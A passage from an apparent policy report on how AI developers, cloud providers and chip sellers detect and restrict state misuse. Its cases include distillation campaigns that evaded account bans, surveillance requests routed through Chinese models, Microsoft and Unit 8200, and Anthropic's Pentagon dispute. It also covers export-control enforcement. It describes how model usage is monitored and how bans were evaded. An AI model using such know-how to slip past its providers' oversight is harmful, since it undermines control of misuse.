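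Other companies also report threats in which they have a commercial stake. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) puts distillation first in its title. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes apparently Chinese accounts that generated false claims about ChatGPT and posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. A covert foreign campaign is a fair subject for a threat report, but OpenAI depends on data centres, and linking an argument against them to China could help its business.

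Anthropic had a strong motive to stop Alibaba's copying campaign, but banning accounts didn't end it. When Anthropic banned the first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If Anthropic had this much trouble stopping such a conspicuous campaign, a surveillance office that draws less attention should also be able to return after a ban.

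The investigation also turned up state surveillance by accident. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, probably connected with the Chinese army, had loaded data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu and wanted to know whether that person was behaving abnormally. Engineers working on a city police system had used DeepSeek to build a tool that compared people's movements with police records. Anthropic would normally never have seen these requests, because both customers had chosen Chinese models. It is unknown how many others use Chinese models for the same purpose.

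A company can have selfish reasons to fund investigations that uncover other kinds of misuse, but that doesn't mean it would be as willing to ban a valuable customer. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so it gave up no legitimate market by banning users there. Its other cases mostly involved one or a few accounts, so the lost business (B in the earlier formula) was close to zero. None of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved an American or western European agency. It did link a propaganda operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a partner of the United States, but that also meant banning only one user, which is an easier decision than banning a government with a large contract would be.

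### Checking the companies' claims

Nobody knows how many operations the companies have missed. Two AI developers could estimate how many operations use both their models by comparing the ones each has found, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one developer has found 20 such operations and the other 15, with five on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The companies know of 30 between them, so they have missed about half.

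The estimate would probably be too low, because tips between the companies put extra cases on both lists and an operation that hides well from one company probably hides well from the other. A rough minimum would still be better than nothing. The companies would have to compare all their cases, including unpublished ones, to calculate it.

Outsiders have little chance to check who was behind an operation because the evidence is in private conversations. The press mostly passes on what the companies report. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, for example, presented the Malian consultant's identity as Anthropic's own assessment. Anthropic does give different levels of confidence: high about the Iranian units, medium that a contractor ran one Chinese monitoring operation, and low that another contractor was behind an attempt to recruit informants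 among Uyghurs in Syria.

Security companies often identify hackers by grouping attacks that use similar malware. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects this to get a lot harder as state hackers use AI to produce more varied tools. AI developers have other evidence, because users tell the model about their jobs, bosses and plans. Anthropic identified two members of one Chinese hacking group as university students, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. Users can lie about such things, but keeping up a false identity through months of daily work takes discipline.

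A few cases have some outside support. S2T's project closely matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Microsoft independently described a method that Anthropic saw a Russian espionage group using to attack hotel guests. After OpenAI accused Russian users in August 2026 of promoting a dubious think tank, researchers said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). This evidence supports details such as a product's features or a think tank's dishonesty more than it supports the companies' claims about which government was responsible.

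Even this much checking is impossible for Anthropic's biology cases, because the company withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect scientists who may have intended no harm.

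## Case reports: when a government is the paying customer

The covert state users in AI developers' threat reports brought in little money and often had no right to the service, so the developers lost little by banning them. A defence ministry with a signed contract is a harder case. The supplier knows exactly who the customer is, earns money from it and has usually promised not to read its files. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have each had a customer like this, on very different terms.

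### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's main electronic intelligence unit. In 2022 it reportedly began using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that the unit had concluded its own computers could not hold a whole population's calls. The information came from intelligence sources who spoke to The Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine.

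Microsoft had looked into the Israeli military's use of its products before that investigation appeared. In May 2025, after employees and the public complained, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. It reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud supplied by other companies.

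Those blind spots were real, but the phone calls were outside both of them, on Microsoft's own machines in the Netherlands. The Guardian reported on 6 August that these machines held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July. If all of it were ordinary telephone-quality audio, it would come to about 400 million hours. The imaginary ministry in the earlier example, which collected only records of who called whom, would need 630 years to fill the same space. A provider therefore has a much better chance of noticing stored recordings than stored call records.

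On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, helped by outside technical consultants, to conduct a second review. The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages but did not open the ministry's files, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff from the company's president, Brad Smith. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Smith announced that the reviewers had found evidence for parts of it, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled the subscriptions concerned.

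Microsoft already knew who the customer was, how much storage it was using, in which country, and which AI services it had bought. That was enough to justify asking an intelligence agency questions, but not to show whose calls were in the archive, or even that it contained calls, since a military might also store drone video or backups. Reading the files could have settled this (unless the unit had used confidential computing), but Microsoft had promised customers not to. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of those privacy commitments.

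The sceptics' claim about information is therefore only partly right in this case. Microsoft needed outsiders to tell it what the storage was for, but once it knew what to look for, its ordinary business records, most of which must have existed in May, gave it enough evidence to act.

The first review missed them partly because Microsoft's staff did not speak up. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, explains that the people who knew most were the least forthcoming with the reviewers. For the second review, a global team flew to Israel. Microsoft has since promised to re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, which suggests one possible cause. An employee with a clearance from the customer's government may not be allowed to tell head office what the customer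 is doing.

Microsoft's motive to act became much stronger after the story was published. A shareholder proposal from the Intercommunity Peace and Justice Center (IPJC, 2026) complains that The Guardian identified the misuse and Microsoft's own human rights checks did not. IHRB adds that Microsoft was alarmed because storing the data in Europe exposed it to European Union law. Both pressures depended on somebody talking to a journalist. Microsoft also gave up fairly little business by acting, because it disabled only some of the ministry's services and kept the rest of its work there, including cybersecurity.

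The cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local news outlets that the unit had backed up the data beforehand and that the army had lost no operational capability. Officials have a reason to play down the damage, but Microsoft's final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, also refers to press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

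That account, published in June 2026, announces five changes:

- a stricter review before Microsoft signs contracts for national security work
- a closer look at how it oversees security clearances in some foreign markets
- periodic reviews of its policies as conflicts and projects change
- more guidance for employees on what customers may do and how to report doubts
- a new channel, which employees can use anonymously, for reporting misuse of its technology.

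None of these changes involves reading customers' content, and Microsoft does not mention automatic checks of usage records, such as an alert when a foreign intelligence agency's storage grows very quickly. The changes should mainly help employees who already know something to tell head office. That is sensible, since such reporting apparently failed in May 2025, but it won't help if no employee knows anything. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises the company for never having examined the data itself and for not mentioning that staff had left its Israeli subsidiary, including the general manager.

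### Google and Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The Intercept reported in May 2025 that Google knew before signing that it could not fully monitor how Israel used the technology, or prevent harmful uses. A consultant that Google hired to assess the deal had advised it to withhold AI tools. In October 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that the contract forbids both companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service.

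Google has said that the Nimbus work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. If the reports are right, Google would have little power to enforce that. It could see roughly what Microsoft saw, such as bills and storage volumes, but even if the Guardian reported misuse, as it did in Microsoft's case, Google would have no contractual right to cut the customer off. A company in that position also has less reason to look for misuse, because anything it finds can embarrass it and it can't stop what it finds.

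Terms like these also make other companies' monitoring less effective. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings to Amazon, the other Nimbus supplier. Unit 8200 could therefore leave a provider that had kept its right to refuse for one that had reportedly given it up.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike Microsoft and Google, which were dealing with a foreign government, Anthropic was in a dispute with its own. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute in detail.

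By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some kinds of intelligence collection. They prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. The surveillance ban was narrower than Microsoft's, which covers civilians in any country. It would not have barred the Pentagon from using Claude on an archive of foreigners' phone calls like Unit 8200's.

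Anthropic also had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, a program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and, unlike the commercial version's filters, the program can't block anything. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, but the clearance did not let it see what the Pentagon was doing.

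A company that supplies a government mostly has to ask how its product is being used. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. In court, Anthropic submitted press reports linking the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael's memo of 2 March still listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat. That precedent is discouraging for any company that wants to monitor a government customer, because asking was one of the few methods Anthropic had.

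The main argument was about the contract. From autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop them. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

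Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a step that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented.

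Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin struck down the first designation, which was made under a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

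On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the definition covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive. Anthropic can't switch off a delivered model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

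The courts reached different results on the definition of risk partly because they applied different laws. Their disagreement about the Pentagon's motive is more important for other AI companies. If Lin is right, a company can set limits on its product and defend them publicly, and the government can only respond by buying elsewhere. If the appeals court is right, refusing a term the Pentagon considers essential can be enough to get a company the label.

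For now the second designation stands, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) considered a rehearing likely, because since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

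### The price of restricting one's own government

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times as much. Most of the lost revenue would have come from other customers. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the label, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model.

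Anthropic had reason to make its estimate high because it was asking for an emergency order. Lin granted one on 26 March, which prevented much of the damage. The Washington court, which in April refused to suspend the other designation, described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Even so, the threat weakens the incentive to monitor. In the earlier formula, legal penalties were a reason to monitor. Here the government threatened a penalty for restricting a customer, so that penalty belongs on the other side of the inequality, with the cost of monitoring and the lost business. The lost business is also larger than one contract, because a government can pressure thousands of other firms. Microsoft faced no comparable threat when it disabled services to Israel.

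Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT, as users rallied behind the company, according to The Decoder. Claude was also good enough that the Pentagon found it hard to do without, so Anthropic could risk angering its own government more than most suppliers can. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April several agencies were making arrangements to use Anthropic's next model, Mythos.

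Other companies may still conclude that refusing the government's demands is risky. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

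OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and accepted the wording Anthropic had refused. It also stated three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* relies on technical controls to enforce them.

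| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted uses | a wide range of military and intelligence work, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | "all lawful purposes", together with OpenAI's stated red lines |
| Where the model runs | on systems belonging to the Pentagon, its contractors and cloud partners | in the cloud only, not on weapons or other devices in the field |
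| What the developer can check | no access to prompts or risk scores | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers to verify that the Pentagon respects the red lines |
| Staff involvement | responds to feedback and requests from the Pentagon | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearance stay involved |

On paper, OpenAI can find out much more than Anthropic could. *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) criticises other AI developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, in which nobody at the company would have known if the Pentagon had broken the rules.

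But OpenAI may have less right to object to what it finds. SQ Magazine reports that OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or policy requires human control. The government can change its own policy. The contract also refers to existing surveillance law, and Amodei's main objection was that this law does not deal with what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about people and have a model combine them into profiles of everyone in a city. If OpenAI's classifier flagged this, the Pentagon could reply that each step was lawful.

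Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He wrote the memo within hours of OpenAI's deal, when he headed a rival that had just lost the customer. Nobody outside has tested the classifiers on this kind of work, and the published tests of other developers' filters did not cover surveillance.

The Washington ruling adds a legal problem. If a supplier is a risk whenever it might stop its product from working, even with good intentions, then a company that runs live safety software around its model might fit the definition better than Anthropic did. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's software, so it is unlikely to object soon. But OpenAI would have to consider that it could be treated as a risk before it blocked something the Pentagon badly wanted. A supplier with both Anthropic's contractual limits and OpenAI's access would have more power to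 prevent misuse than either company had, which would probably make this arrangement the hardest to sell to a defence ministry.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His and Trump's posts contain a serious argument beneath the insults. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but citizens have no say over who runs an AI company. If executives can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, they hold a power nobody gave them. An executive with worse judgement than Amodei's could use it to obstruct a justified war or extract a higher price.

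Thayer (2026) also makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Soldiers can't plan around a tool that may refuse to work. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best evidence for its complaint, since a general can't wait for a company's approval during an attack.

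The sceptics' point about information strengthens the government's case. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts and had no access to the intelligence behind an operation, so it was badly placed to judge particular missions. Amodei partly agreed, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit uses case by case.

Anthropic replied that its two limits were conditions of sale, which it had stated in advance. A drug manufacturer can likewise refuse to sell a drug for executions without controlling how prisons are run. Amodei also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a supplier is usually the best judge of what its product can't safely do. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic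 as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the limits would have barely hindered it in the short term.

This reply is convincing for limits that both sides accept before the work starts, but weaker once a military depends on a product and the supplier wants to add a limit or interpret an old one more strictly. In Anthropic's case, the limits were old and the Pentagon wanted to change the terms. Microsoft's June 2026 reforms also begin with checks before a contract is signed, when refusing does the least damage to both sides.

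The appeal to elected authority also depends on who is under surveillance. Americans who learn that their government spies on them can vote against it, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections, so those elections give them no protection from Unit 8200. Berger doubts that courts or security agencies' internal watchdogs reliably restrain such programmes, since judges in many democracies tend to defer to the executive on national security. Berger therefore sees an important role for technology companies, but worries about how well they can judge these questions. Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say. That might stop a company from rashly cutting off an ally, but it would also let a friendly government seek Washington's help to keep its surveillance running.

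Governments can avoid the argument by relying less on outside suppliers. Berger expects security agencies to become more cautious about private firms, particularly foreign ones, if companies cut them off more often. No cloud provider or AI developer could cut off an agency that ran an open-weight model on its own chips.

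## Enforcement records: what chip sellers and data-centre operators knew about their buyers

A state that runs AI models on its own chips first has to obtain them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The record of these export controls is a fairly easy test of whether companies notice forbidden buyers, because a seller has to establish who is buying and where the chips will go, but seldom has to judge how they will be used. When the controls fail, prosecutors and congressional committees publish sums, dates and sworn testimony, which are much harder to get when somebody misuses a hosted AI model.

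### How a chip gets to a forbidden user

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or to distributors, which sell mainly to resellers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors but many small resellers worldwide. Each company has a record only of its own buyer, so a buyer along the way can send a chip on to China, which officials call diversion, even if every sale in the chain looked legal to the seller.

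Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. US law also binds foreign resellers, but American prosecutors have to get them extradited before they can try them. The expected legal penalty (P in the earlier formula) is therefore small for a chip maker that sells through intermediaries.

A Chinese company can also get access to chips without smuggling, by renting them over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Until November 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate such rentals, except in a few cases such as knowingly helping somebody build weapons of mass destruction. The data centre's operator has billing records for these customers, but Nvidia sees them only if the operator shares them.

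Customers can reach finished AI models in the same way. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. Better identity checks would not have prevented OpenAI's sales, since it openly permits some Chinese-owned customers in places where it can enforce its protections. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended users connected with Alibaba because it suspected them of copying its models. Gatekeeper theory would predict this response, since the suspected copying would harm OpenAI itself.

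### Servers worth $510 million

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced AI chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes one of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, as a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the American company that built the servers. Another defendant ran part of its Taiwan office. Prosecutors have not named or charged the company, which news reports identify as Super Micro. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

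A company in South-East Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The manufacturer's compliance team checked on this buyer in August 2025 by auditing a warehouse, where the conspirators had allegedly set out non-working replicas of the missing servers. They later used some of these replicas to prepare for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Even if the audit had exposed the replicas, it would have done so about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had left.

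If the allegations are true, a co-founder on the manufacturer's board knew where the servers were going but the staff responsible for finding out did not, and the people who had the information profited from the sales. Microsoft had a milder version of this problem because the employees who knew most about Unit 8200 were the least forthcoming with the company's reviewers. Hiring more compliance staff doesn't solve the problem unless they have the authority to overrule a co-founder.

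On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. They allege that he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers, some of which had ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar.

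Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three other people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was founded in 2023, and within about two years its Malaysian subsidiary had received at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or roughly 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's analysis of customs records. *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a commentary very hostile to the chip maker, relays these figures. The hypothetical interior ministry in the earlier example needed 24 chips to read a whole country's text messages, so 136,000 chips would be enough for more than 5,000 such ministries.

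Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, although the government had never formally told it to. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia had asked to see its chips, and it gave up a very large customer when it didn't get a satisfactory answer.

Nvidia also had a strong hint that somebody in Washington was worried. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed the month before. The date of the block is somewhat uncertain, because Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026) puts it in October 2025.

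Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the block (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A chip maker can refuse to sell to a customer, but it depends on every server builder and reseller to recognise the customer behind an order and refuse too.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). This was at least a year after Nvidia's own block, whichever date for that block is correct.

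### Who made the discovery

If the allegations in the server case are true, the seller's audit failed. The FBI and the Commerce Department investigated the case, and the Justice Department has not said what first made them suspicious.

Credit is harder to assign in the Megaspeed case. Gioino raises the possibility that the US government suspected the company as early as 2024. Bloomberg was writing about the company in 2025. In May 2026 Culper Research, an investment firm that profits when its targets' share prices fall, reported that Megaspeed had much deeper ties to China than Nvidia had disclosed. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed after the government requested records but before Culper published its report. Journalists used customs data to find the imports that followed the block.

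In these three discoveries (the diverted servers, the suspicions about Megaspeed and the later imports), no seller clearly found the problem first and without help. This is direct evidence for the sceptics, but the sample is very small and skewed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that the company had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers. A refused sale leaves no missing chips for a prosecutor or reporter to find, so public cases undercount sellers' successes, and they also omit diversions that nobody has noticed.

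The customs data are the most awkward evidence for Nvidia, because reporters used them to find $787 million worth of its chips going to a customer it had blocked. Nvidia could presumably have bought or requested similar records and found the shipments too, which suggests that it lacked motive or effort more than information. It could not have obtained some of the other evidence. The New York Times reported on 8 December, citing US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency, which no chip maker could have learned from shipping documents.

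### What Nvidia says, and what it stands to lose

In a written statement to the House on 1 December 2026, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had complied with all export laws and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. After Huang was questioned for 11 hours in a closed session, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China. On 3 December Huang told senators that the supply chain was "complicated and vast", with leaks along the way, probably at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", and that Nvidia needed to work with the government to protect it.

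This is a good defence for a chip that has passed through two resellers, but a much weaker one for Megaspeed's chips, because Nvidia knew the company well enough to inspect it. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang had once claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and that some had since reportedly turned up in a data-centre project in Shanghai (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). Counting chips on one day doesn't show where they go next.

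Huang's knowledge is also in dispute. The House committee's Republican majority said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it stopped selling. Huang said he learned of the block "quite a bit later", while Teter testified that he told Huang "right away", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He has acknowledged a romantic relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. He told senators he did not believe she was a spy. Prosecutors have not accused him or Nvidia of taking part in smuggling.

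Nvidia earns as much from a chip that ends up in Shanghai as from one that stays in Malaysia. It therefore has little commercial reason to look beyond its direct customers, and some reason to oppose rules that would require it to. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of successfully lobbying to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill.

Nvidia has since faced consequences for being exposed. Huang was briefly out of his job, the board opened an investigation, and the company missed the deadline for a quarterly report for the first time since 2006. As with Microsoft, most of this pressure came after the press coverage. That pressure probably gives every chip seller a better reason to check its large customers, at least while people remember the scandal.

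Nvidia has also gone from making location checks optional to requiring them for certain overseas cloud providers, but it still opposes a remote off switch. An off switch would cost it more sales than location checks do, because a foreign government may accept a seller that knows where the chips are but is unlikely to want one that can turn them off.

Several officials partly blamed the government. Meeks asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, demanded a list of all recent "is informed" letters, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

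The government had also been sending sellers mixed signals. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the Commerce Department's presumption that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China. The department began to consider each application on its merits instead. If the government wants some sales to China but is worried about others, it needs to tell companies which customers it is worried about.

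### Checks that would tell sellers more

Avellar and Grunewald set out ten ways to verify where exported chips are, who has them and what they are for. They think the United States could introduce all ten within about a year. The following table covers the ones that go beyond checking a customer's name and stated business. "Commerce" means the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

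| Check | What it would add | Who would do it | Main cost | Rated effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing a sample of chips through the paperwork | whether invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs agree | exporter, outside auditor or Commerce | staff time, though software could do much of the reading | low |
| Visit to the data centre | whether the right chips are there that day | Commerce or outside auditor | travel and trained inspectors | high |
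| Live video inspection | much the same, without the visit | Commerce or outside auditor | cameras or staff to carry them | medium |
| Random return requests | whether particular chips are still in the country | owner posts the chip to a US embassy or similar office | secure storage and trained staff there | high |
| Location verification | roughly where each working chip is | chip maker | under $1m to develop, then $2.5m to $12.5m a year | high |
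| Audit of compute sold | how much computing each cloud customer gets | cloud provider, with Commerce or an auditor reviewing | access to customers' billing and usage records | medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and no one has tested the checks against real smugglers.

Location verification times how long a chip takes to reply to a server. Signals in an optical cable travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because the network may be busy, and a skilled owner may be able to distort the timing. The check also requires the chip to be installed and connected, so it would have shown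 nothing while the $510 million worth of servers was in transit. An inspector could later have asked, however, why thousands of supposedly installed chips had never replied.

Even at $12.5 million a year, running the system's servers would cost less than 0.3% of the value of the hardware that Megaspeed's subsidiary alone received. Cost therefore can't be why sellers didn't have such a system years ago.

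In a random return request, Commerce picks a few serial numbers and the owner has a day or two to send in those chips. The owner loses little, because data centres routinely replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. If a buyer has secretly sent 1,000 of its 10,000 chips abroad and Commerce asks for 30 at random, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that at least one is missing. If the buyer has sent away only the 24 chips that the ministry needed, the chance falls to about 7%. Random requests are therefore very good at exposing bulk smuggling, but they would usually miss the handful of chips that would be enough for many kinds of surveillance.

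The server case also suggests ways to improve ordinary visits. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of the people who meet them and to make sure the equipment works, which would expose a replica even if its label were convincing.

An audit of compute sold is the only check in the table that concerns what happens after the chips are installed. Cloud providers would apply the compute accounting formula to large customers and report the totals twice a year. The reports would show a regulator that a restricted company was renting thousands of chips, but not what it was using them for. A location check can't detect such rentals, because the chips would be where they should be.

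The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 budget year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little for all this work. They would therefore hand many of the checks to outside auditors accredited by Commerce, but no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters choose and pay the auditors, the threat of losing accreditation will have to outweigh the auditors' wish to keep a client.

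### Bills and rules at the end of 2026

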